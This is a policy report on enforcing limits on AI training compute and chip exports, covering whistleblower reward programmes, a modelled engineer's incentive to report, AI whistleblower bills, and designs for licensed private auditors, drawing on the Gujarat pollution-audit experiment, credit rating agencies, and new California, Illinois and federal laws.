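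Finally, people can sue for their own losses, but only if they know that someone has injured them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The complainants' lawyer had trouble finding people to represent, because users could not tell which advertisements they had missed.

Runs that exceed compute limits and diverted chips may injure nobody in particular. Federal courts require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury, so Congress cannot easily let everyone sue over them. A False Claims Act suit avoids this problem because the injury is the government's and the private person sues on the government's claim.

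The table shows who would know enough to use each device.

| Device | Hidden training run | Diverted chip | Unauthorised user of a restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Almost nobody outside the company; a rival could only guess | A competing chip dealer | A security firm that sees access for sale online |
| Rewarded tip | Engineers and the staff who run the cluster | Freight agents, warehouse workers, data-centre technicians | The developer's account staff, or analysts at an approved firm |
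| Suit for the government | The same insiders, if the company lied to get federal money | The same insiders, if the government lost money, such as unpaid customs duty | The same insiders, if the developer falsely promised a federal customer to restrict access |
| Victim's suit | Nobody | Nobody | The victim of a hack, if they can trace it to that user |

Complaints are most useful against unauthorised users, because anyone who resells access has to find buyers. For hidden runs and diverted chips, the agency has to persuade insiders to come forward.

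### What the reward programmes pay

The SEC's programme is the larger of the two. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) compares the programme's recent years, and Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) gives the number of people paid in the first three of those years.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People paid | Total paid | SEC enforcement actions |
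|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | 348 |

In 2026 the SEC paid one person for every 400 tips it received. That ratio is only a rough guide to an informant's chances, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and many tips contain nothing useful. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025.

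The share of people who are paid when they claim an award after a successful case is a better guide. In 2025 the SEC paid 48 claimants and refused 275, so about 15% succeeded. Some of those it refused had sent information that investigators never used. The rate varies a good deal. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

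Most awards are much smaller than the totals suggest. Wang found that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million paid by August 2026, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Wang's outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, and it quotes an advocate who calls the small awards self-defeating.

The CFTC's payments are even less regular. It received 1,697 tips in fiscal year 2025 but approved only two awards, worth $4.6 million (Whistleblower Network News's *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*). In September 2026 it announced ten awards worth more than $150 million within days of approving new award rules, and in November it paid more than $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026)). Since 2014 it has awarded over $580 million, in cases with over $5.1 billion in sanctions (A&O Shearman's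 *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026)).

Informants wait years for this money. The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) puts the agency's average delay at over two and a half years, measured from the deadline for claiming an award. That excludes the time taken by the investigation and any court case, which come before the deadline. The CFTC admits that the wait could discourage future informants.

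To save the time officials spent debating percentages, the CFTC now presumes that an informant should get the full 30% when this comes to $5 million or less. It expects about 82% of successful claims to qualify. The rule took effect on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026), and copies one the SEC adopted in 2020.

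Suits under the False Claims Act bring in more money. The Justice Department reported recovering more than $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, including about $2.4 billion from cases that private individuals had started. They filed 979 new suits that year.

These sums show that insiders supply valuable evidence, but they don't measure how many violations the rewards prevented. Informants were involved in about 42% of the CFTC's enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024, and the agency might have discovered some of those violations without them.

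### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out what makes people report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers spent about two hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to record 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

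At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. A third or more also had a grudge. Money played a part in only 27% of cases, but few of these people had any prospect of a reward, as only four used a legal channel that could have paid one. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, and about half suffered career damage. Besides retaliation, the main deterrents were disapproval from colleagues and doubt that anyone would act on the report.

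The sample is small and contains only people who reported successfully and became well known, so it cannot show why others stayed silent and probably undercounts anonymous informants. The finding on motives is more credible because an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could have earned large rewards under the False Claims Act, also found that integrity, justice and altruism mattered most.

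Beri and Baker advise an AI whistleblower office to pay informants a large share of the penalty, perhaps more than the 30% available in finance, because AI staff who report violations give up lucrative careers. The share must stay below 100%, or a company and an informant could break the law together and split the profit. The office should also accept anonymous tips, employ enough staff to read them, protect informants from retaliation and threats of violence, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it.

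Most of the whistleblowers in these cases made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which typically went on for about three years. The over-limit run in the earlier example lasted 87 days and was illegal for only 29 of them. A report made at the usual speed would come far too late to stop it, so an AI office would need to reach potential informants before anything went wrong, for example through compulsory training.

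### An engineer's decision

Suppose an engineer who earns $1 million a year discovers the over-limit run. The numbers below are assumptions, matched to the evidence above where possible.

The company would pay a $50 million fine, and the award would be 20% of that, or $10 million. The engineer has a 15% chance of getting it, based on the SEC's success rate for 2025. That is probably too high, since the agency must first win a case. Payment takes five years. If the engineer discounts future money by 10% a year, the possible award is worth about $900,000 today.

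Reporting has a 50% chance of damaging the engineer's career. If it does, the engineer would earn $500,000 less a year for four years and lose $2 million in company shares, a total loss of $4 million. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $2 million, and an engineer who cared only about money would keep quiet.

The table shows how changes to the design affect this result.

| Design | Value of the award | Expected cost | Net result |
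|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.9 million | $2.0 million | −$1.1 million |
| Minimum award of 30% | $1.4 million | $2.0 million | −$0.6 million |
| Payment after two years | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | −$0.8 million |
| Chance of success doubled to 30% | $1.9 million | $2.0 million | −$0.1 million |
| Anonymity cuts the risk of career damage to 20% | $0.9 million | $0.8 million | +$0.1 million |
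| Legal protection recovers half of any loss | $0.9 million | $1.0 million | −$0.1 million |
| All five changes | $3.7 million | $0.4 million | +$3.3 million |

Anonymity helps most here, and faster payment on its own helps least. Anonymity is hard to provide when only a dozen people know about a run, but the agency can hide the source by making the inspection look like one of its random visits.

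Few people would decide purely on these figures. An engineer with a strong moral motive might accept a loss of $100,000 but not one of $1.1 million, so a reward can be useful without covering the whole loss. But an 85% chance of getting nothing would worry most people more than the average suggests.

The size of the fine matters more than any of these changes. With the $2 billion fine from the earlier example, the same 20% award would be worth about $37 million to the engineer. A low statutory cap on fines therefore weakens deterrence by limiting both what the company can lose and what an informant can earn.

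The result also depends on who the informant is. A cloud technician who earns $100,000 a year and owns no shares might face a 50% chance of losing $50,000 a year for four years, an expected loss of $100,000. The original $10 million award is easily worth that risk. An agency may get more tips for its money by advertising the programme to contractors and data-centre staff than by raising awards until they tempt senior engineers.

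Offering a percentage of the fine also gives the engineer a reason to wait until the run is illegal before reporting it. An AI programme should therefore offer a fixed payment for a warning that proves correct. For example, a 60% chance of receiving $4 million after one year would be worth about $2.2 million, enough to cover the engineer's expected cost. The money could come from earlier fines, as it does at the SEC. To discourage false alarms, the agency should require evidence that managers planned the overrun, such as a job scheduled to continue past day 58.

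The programme should also cut awards for informants who delay reporting. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

### Laws and bills for AI

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report chip smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026, but the House still had to vote on it. Informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and US export fines can reach twice the value of the goods. A company that diverted $100 million of chips could pay a $200 million fine, of which an informant, such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia, would receive at least $20 million.

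The fine can be hard to collect, since a smuggler may work through a shell company with no assets in the United States. Congress could count the value of any chips the government seizes towards the award. American employment law would also do little to protect a worker whose employer is in Malaysia, so Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign informants the special US visas available to witnesses in criminal cases.

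The bill's 60-day deadline for opening an investigation may be as important as the reward money. Potential informants often doubt that anyone will act, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has let a backlog of end-use checks build up. If tips also sat waiting, informants would soon stop sending them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, but it would not reward them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried unsuccessfully to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500.

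This wider coverage matters because few laws yet limit what AI developers may do. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover the risks that worried them. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A statute should cancel such promises where they would stop someone from reporting to the government.

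Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Under US laws for airline and nuclear workers, once a worker shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

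A California law has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. It covers those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify. The law would probably not cover an engineer who keeps a training run going or the cloud provider's technician. If they worked in California, the state's general whistleblower law would still protect them for reporting a breach of the law.

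Congress may replace some of these state rules. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, a sponsor's office says that a House package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. None of its bills had reached a floor vote by mid-September. If the package passes without whistleblower protections, staff could have less protection than they do now.

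### False tips, divided loyalties and leaked secrets

Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. According to Beri and Baker, critics say that the SEC's whistleblower office, with 30 to 50 employees, is too small. At 27,000 tips a year, each employee would have to handle between 540 and 900. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips, though they expect some strong cases to come out of it. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025.

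Beri and Baker reply that bad tips do little harm to compliance unless the agency acts on them. But the agency still has to spend time reviewing them. If an AI office received 2,000 tips a year and spent a day on each, it would need about nine officials just to read and sort them. It could save time by asking every informant for a detail it can check, such as a job number, a date or the name of a cluster.

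Malicious tips are more dangerous, because an angry employee or a rival might forge a log. But a tip can be true even if the informant has a grudge, as many real whistleblowers did. Before accusing anyone, the agency should compare the evidence with records the informant could not have altered, such as customer payments or the electricity company's readings. It should also prosecute people who knowingly lie to it.

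Companies object that rewards turn colleagues into spies and encourage staff to bypass internal channels that could fix a problem sooner. The SEC partly addresses this by allowing larger awards for people who report internally first. If they then come to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their tip as received on the date of the internal report. That would be too long for a training run that ends on day 87, so an AI agency might allow a week. It should not require internal reports where managers are hiding the violation, since a report would give them time to alter the records.

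Payment may weaken the moral motive that seems to drive most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence on this, but also found that rewards make people more likely to report. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Much depends on how the agency presents the money. Engineers may be more comfortable with compensation for a lost career than with a prize for informing on their colleagues.

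An informant could also leak valuable secrets. Katyal treats whistleblowing as a remedy for trade secrecy, which prevents outsiders from examining how AI systems work. US law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but not people who post the same material online. Reporting the over-limit run would require only the job records and perhaps a few messages from managers, so the agency should tell informants not to send model weights.

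## Licensing auditors whom companies pay

An agency gets tips only when somebody sends them, so it still needs routine checks. If it has too few officials for these, it can license private firms to do them. The government sets the standard and licenses firms to audit against it, and each company chooses one of those firms and pays it. Accounting firms audit public companies on roughly these terms, and most current American plans for auditing AI developers copy this arrangement. The obvious weakness is that the auditors' income depends on the companies they judge. An experiment in India measured how much harm this does and tested a remedy.

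### The case for private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, set out the most ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete by inventing better tests and cheaper rules. A regulator whose clients missed the targets would lose its licence.

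Private firms can pay what skilled engineers earn, which civil service pay scales rarely allow. They might also invent methods that no agency has yet. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but cannot do this with an AI model that stays on its developer's servers, or reproduce the largest training runs in their own laboratories. She therefore wants a market that draws private investment into new ways of regulating AI.

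Advocates also expect private bodies to adapt faster. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models' weights almost every week, so a rule written for one model soon goes out of date. The private bodies he proposes would examine the whole company instead, and the government could authorise several of them to try different methods. Grunewald adds that private capacity grows with the market. If exports of AI chips double, importers have to hire twice as many auditors, whereas an agency has to ask the legislature for a larger budget.

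Ball's scheme is voluntary. A developer that opts in and meets a heightened standard of care gains protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This gives companies a strong reason to join, but people harmed by that misuse would lose a possible claim against the developer. Developers also choose their certifier, and a lax certifier would sell the same legal protection as a strict one, so Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom would have to work well.

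In Hadfield and Clark's version, the main safeguard is that the government measures outcomes. It can do that for car accidents, but catastrophic failures of AI models should be very rare. Suppose a careful private regulator and a lax one have two clients each, and the chance of such a failure each year is 1% for each of the careful regulator's clients and 2% for each of the lax one's. The careful regulator would have a 90% chance of going five years without a failure, and the lax one would have an 82% chance. The government could not tell them apart by their records, so it would have to check samples of their work.

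### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has made its most polluting factories hire private environmental auditors since 1996. An auditor visits a plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant traditionally chose the auditor and paid the fee. The board could take away a dishonest auditor's accreditation, but it could rarely tell which auditors were dishonest.

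Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants. They left about half of them in the ordinary system. For the other half, they changed several things at once:

- A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
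- Engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants again, and the auditors knew that this would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

At the end, the researchers sent engineers to measure pollution at plants in both groups, so they did not have to rely on the auditors to judge the result.

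The ordinary audits missed most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules during the same period and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

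The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the board concentrated its heaviest penalties, including closure, on extreme violations. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

Because the researchers changed the rules at the same time, nobody knows how much each one contributed. A government that adopts the central pool but lets companies keep choosing their auditors cannot assume it will get the same result. A second experiment by the same researchers, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), also suggests that more checking achieves little by itself. They doubled official inspections at some Gujarat plants by adding random visits, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra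 visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen themselves. This supports the earlier advice to add visits where officials suspect trouble instead of drawing them all by lot.

Gujarat's auditors measured things that another engineer could measure again. Chip counts are similar, since a second inspector can count the same racks the next day. But much AI auditing requires judgement, such as whether a developer's safety process is adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Back-checks of that work would have to test whether the auditor interviewed the right people and examined the right records.

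### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid the rating agencies, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to match.

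By the 2000s, banks were bundling thousands of mortgages into securities and needed the top rating, AAA, to sell them. Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an employee at one rating agency thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

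The agencies were government-recognised, much as AI auditors would be. Scholl argues that they had no reason to act differently, because the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once. S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims over its ratings in 2015, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. The fees were only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also underestimated how many homeowners could default together if house prices fell nationwide. A fully independent agency might have made the same mistake.

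Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse, though advocates of regulatory markets hope it will improve auditing. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third rating agency, Fitch, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained customers, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, which became less useful for predicting defaults. Competition helps when customers want a good product, but a company under audit may just want a clean report, whether or not it is accurate.

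Assigning auditors by lottery would stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The second year in Gujarat suggests that rewarding accuracy could partly answer this objection. An agency could weight the lottery so that auditors whose work survives back-checks receive more assignments. Auditors would then still compete, but to satisfy the agency instead of the client.

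### What the payment rules change

The new AI laws mostly bar companies from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. This is worth doing, as the rating agencies showed. Before 2008, an agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, and that year the main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for the preliminary review as well. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the state's two new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

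Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $400,000 a year from each of six AI developers and expects to keep them all for five years. Each client is worth $2 million, and the firm's licence, without which it would lose all six, is worth $12 million. The firm discovers that one client has broken the rules. If it reports this honestly, it has a 50% chance of losing that client, an expected cost of $1 million. If it files a false report and the agency finds out, it loses its licence. The firm therefore does better financially by reporting honestly if the agency would discover more than one in 12 false reports, or about 8%.

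| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Value of the licence | Detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six clients, each choosing its auditor | $1 million | $12 million | 8% |
| Two clients | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| One client | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |
| A lottery assigns the auditor | None | $2 million or more | Any chance above zero |

There are so few frontier AI developers that many auditors would have only one or two as clients, which is the worst case for their independence. Assigning auditors by lottery solves most of the problem because an auditor no longer loses work by reporting honestly. A company could still offer a bribe or a well-paid job, so the agency also needs back-checks and rules on later employment.

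Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would do little if companies could still pick their auditors, because auditors would be paid from it only if a company picked them. The agency has to both control the money and assign auditors to companies.

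The agency doesn't need to back-check many reports. If an auditor falsifies 10 of its 100 reports and the agency re-examines 20 at random, it has a 90% chance of picking at least one false report. With only five, the chance is 42%. The agency should also watch for results that cluster just inside a limit, as they did in Gujarat, and for companies that change auditors after a bad report.

### Auditors for exported chips

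Grunewald has made the most complete proposal for company-paid auditing of AI chips. Importers of certain high-value goods would have to hire an accredited auditor to check that the goods had not gone to a forbidden place or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would run the programme.

Firms would first apply for accreditation. They could be large accounting firms, manufacturers, new specialists, or companies that already test and certify industrial products. Each would submit an audit plan for BIS to approve, which would set the auditor's duties. The basic method for chips would be the random site visits described earlier, but an auditor could propose a cheaper method that worked as well.

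BIS could require audits as a condition of an export licence, or it could let importers skip the licence if they hire an approved auditor. Skipping the licence would appeal to importers because it would save them a slow application. But it would also remove an official review before shipment, so the audits would have to be good enough to replace that review.

The auditor would have to tell BIS about any evidence of a violation, and BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. The duty to report makes the auditor useful to BIS, because a report sent only to a dishonest importer would alert the importer, who could then move the chips before officials arrived. The rules should therefore forbid the auditor from warning the importer until BIS has decided what to do.

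Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three officials could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. At $200,000 each, 14 officials would cost $2.8 million a year. BIS has some relevant experience, because it already vets trusted foreign buyers, reads their periodic reports and can withdraw their status.

The proposal lets importers choose their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The risk may be greater here because some importers are front companies set up by smugglers, who would pay extra for a lax auditor. BIS could assign auditors by lottery from the accredited firms and collect the fees itself. It should also repeat some of the visits. At the earlier estimate of 840 visits a year for every million chips, repeating 20% would add 168 visits, about a ninth of the number of end-use checks BIS makes now. A team of 6 to 14 people would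 struggle to make those visits alongside its other work, but BIS could hire independent engineers for them, as the Gujarat researchers did.

Officials would still have to look for undeclared sites, because auditors visit only those that importers declare. Smugglers who lie to the exporter or slip chips across a border will never hire an auditor. Only the government can blacklist a company, seize goods or prosecute, and an auditor's warning is of little use if it waits in the same backlog as BIS's unfinished end-use checks. If 2% of the 840 visits raised a suspicion, BIS would receive about 17 reports a year for every million chips, few enough to justify a firm deadline for a decision on each.

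Stein and colleagues divide the work on AI models in a similar way. They think private firms could audit a developer's management and security, and run tests that rely only on a model's answers. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that require access to the model's inner workings. They also suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, so that developers would not choose their own.

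### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any company to have an audit.

Senate Bill 813 creates a mark of official approval for auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. A company may pay such an organisation at market rates but may not tie the payment to the findings. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and funding but need not send the agency its findings about any developer. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill gives no immunity to developers that use these organisations. A court may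 treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a public register, and from 2029 anyone who sells audits of whether an AI company's internal controls satisfy state law must be on it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules, which stop auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from discussing a job with the company during an audit. People who worked on the relevant system at the company must wait 12 months before they can audit it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but legislators removed this. An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

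The auditor gives its report to the company, with a description of anything the auditor could not examine. The law does not require the auditor to report violations to the state. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency may remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Few of them will see the audit, but the auditor's own staff will, and the law protects staff who report their employer.

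Firms will have to pay to register. The state estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If fees covered that and 20 firms registered, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford this more easily than small specialist laboratories, which may understand AI better.

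### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Its Senate Bill 315 applies to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From January 2028, each must retain an outside auditor every year. The law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, for checks on conflicts of interest and for publication of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of that size would not deter a company that stood to gain $100 million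 by breaking its own safety rules.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group of representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, has two levels of audit. It would require a yearly audit of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying.

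Developers that have spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by a new Commerce Department official. This organisation would assess at least every six months whether the framework was good enough. It would send each report to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days.

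Under the bill, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Rating agencies never faced so direct a threat. But a cautious verifier could protect itself by listing every possible weakness in every report, which would make the serious ones hard to find. If officials started to receive reports with 50 findings of equal weight, that would be a warning sign. The bill also requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, even though developers would pay them.

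By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. The July version would have blocked states from imposing new audit duties, and was aimed partly at the Illinois law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to her 19 November summary, the new version would let more protective state laws stand, although she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

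The table compares these laws and proposals with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the audit covers | Who sees the report | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, but not by result | The risks of an AI system | The law does not say | Nothing for the company; an auditor may lose its designation |
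| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | Internal controls needed to obey state law | The company | Nothing further for the company under this law; an auditor who breaks the rules may lose its registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | The public, once the report is published | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
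| FRONTIER Act, large developers (July text) | The developer | The developer, but not by result | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Officials and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (July text) | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The Commerce Department and the developer, together | The same penalties, and a possible emergency order |
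| Export auditors (proposal) | The importer, from accredited firms | The importer | Where chips are and who uses them | BIS, if there is evidence of a violation | BIS investigates; it may penalise a negligent auditor |
| Gujarat after the reform | A lottery | A central pool | Pollution readings | The pollution board | Penalties up to closure, mainly for extreme violations |

No American scheme has copied Gujarat's lottery. California may still revise its approach, since Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on audit standards and on whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies.

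The last column matters as much as the payment rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to support them. Her colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy warns in the Jefferson Public Radio report that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. They have even less reason to do more if a bad report has no consequences.

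### Safety practices, compute totals and levels of assurance

Most of these audits would examine safety practices. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers, but its auditors check whether developers followed their safety frameworks, not how much compute they used. An Illinois auditor might give a clean report to the company in the earlier example whose training run exceeded the limit, because the company's safety framework need not mention its compute permit. Of the American schemes in the table, only the export audits would count chips, and they would not add up the operations in a training run.

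Auditing developers' compliance with frameworks they wrote themselves also encourages vague promises, because a promise to "consider" outside testing is easier to keep than a promise to delay release until a test is complete. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements and by asking the largest developers' verifiers whether the frameworks are adequate.

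Two audits of the same practices can also differ greatly in how much they prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels so that readers can tell how much confidence a report justifies. At the first level, outsiders examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more internal records, talk to staff and look at how the whole company manages risk. At the third, they examine the company for longer and more continuously, and rely less on its word. An audit at the fourth level should withstand deliberate deception and satisfy rival governments that have signed a treaty.

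The first level roughly matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The top two levels depend on research and technical tools that are not ready, including ways to confirm what chips have been doing without trusting the owner's records.

A first-level auditor would probably never ask about the over-limit run. A second-level auditor could compare logged customer work with customer payments, and would catch the run unless the managers had also forged the accounts. Only the fourth level would be designed to detect such a forgery. A government that limits training compute should therefore ask for second-level audits now, and write the comparison of work with payments into the auditor's approved plan.

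## Giving inspectors access to secret evidence

An auditor who compares a developer's logged work with its customers' payments has to see the job log and the invoices. The developer and its customers have good reasons to keep these records from outsiders, but a company that has broken the rules can give the same reasons for refusing access. Inspectors therefore need ways to examine evidence without spreading it, and a way to judge whether a company is refusing in good faith.

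### Five kinds of secret

| Secret | Who suffers if it leaks | What an inspector usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and the victims of anyone who runs the model without its safeguards | Where the copies are and who can read them |
| Training methods | The developer, whose rivals can copy its research | The date, length and total operations of each run |
| Customer data | The customers, and the people named in their files | Account names, model versions and totals |
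| Security weaknesses | The developer, and anyone an intruder could reach through it | Whether a safeguard works, and whether the company has repaired it |
| Classified work | The government that ordered it, and its personnel | How much compute the work used |

Some of these secrets lose their value faster than others. A company can often fix a security weakness within days, and a leaked report about it then does much less harm. But nobody can recall stolen weights, which is another reason for inspectors to examine them only on the company's machines.

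### Why proof and secrecy conflict

Each additional check makes an inspector's finding more reliable but also exposes more secrets. In the earlier example of an over-limit training run, the inspector needs only the total number of operations, but a total that nobody can check proves very little. To check it, the inspector has to open the job log, which also shows which experiments the developer tried and which it abandoned. To confirm that the jobs marked as customer work were real, the inspector also needs customers' names and invoices.

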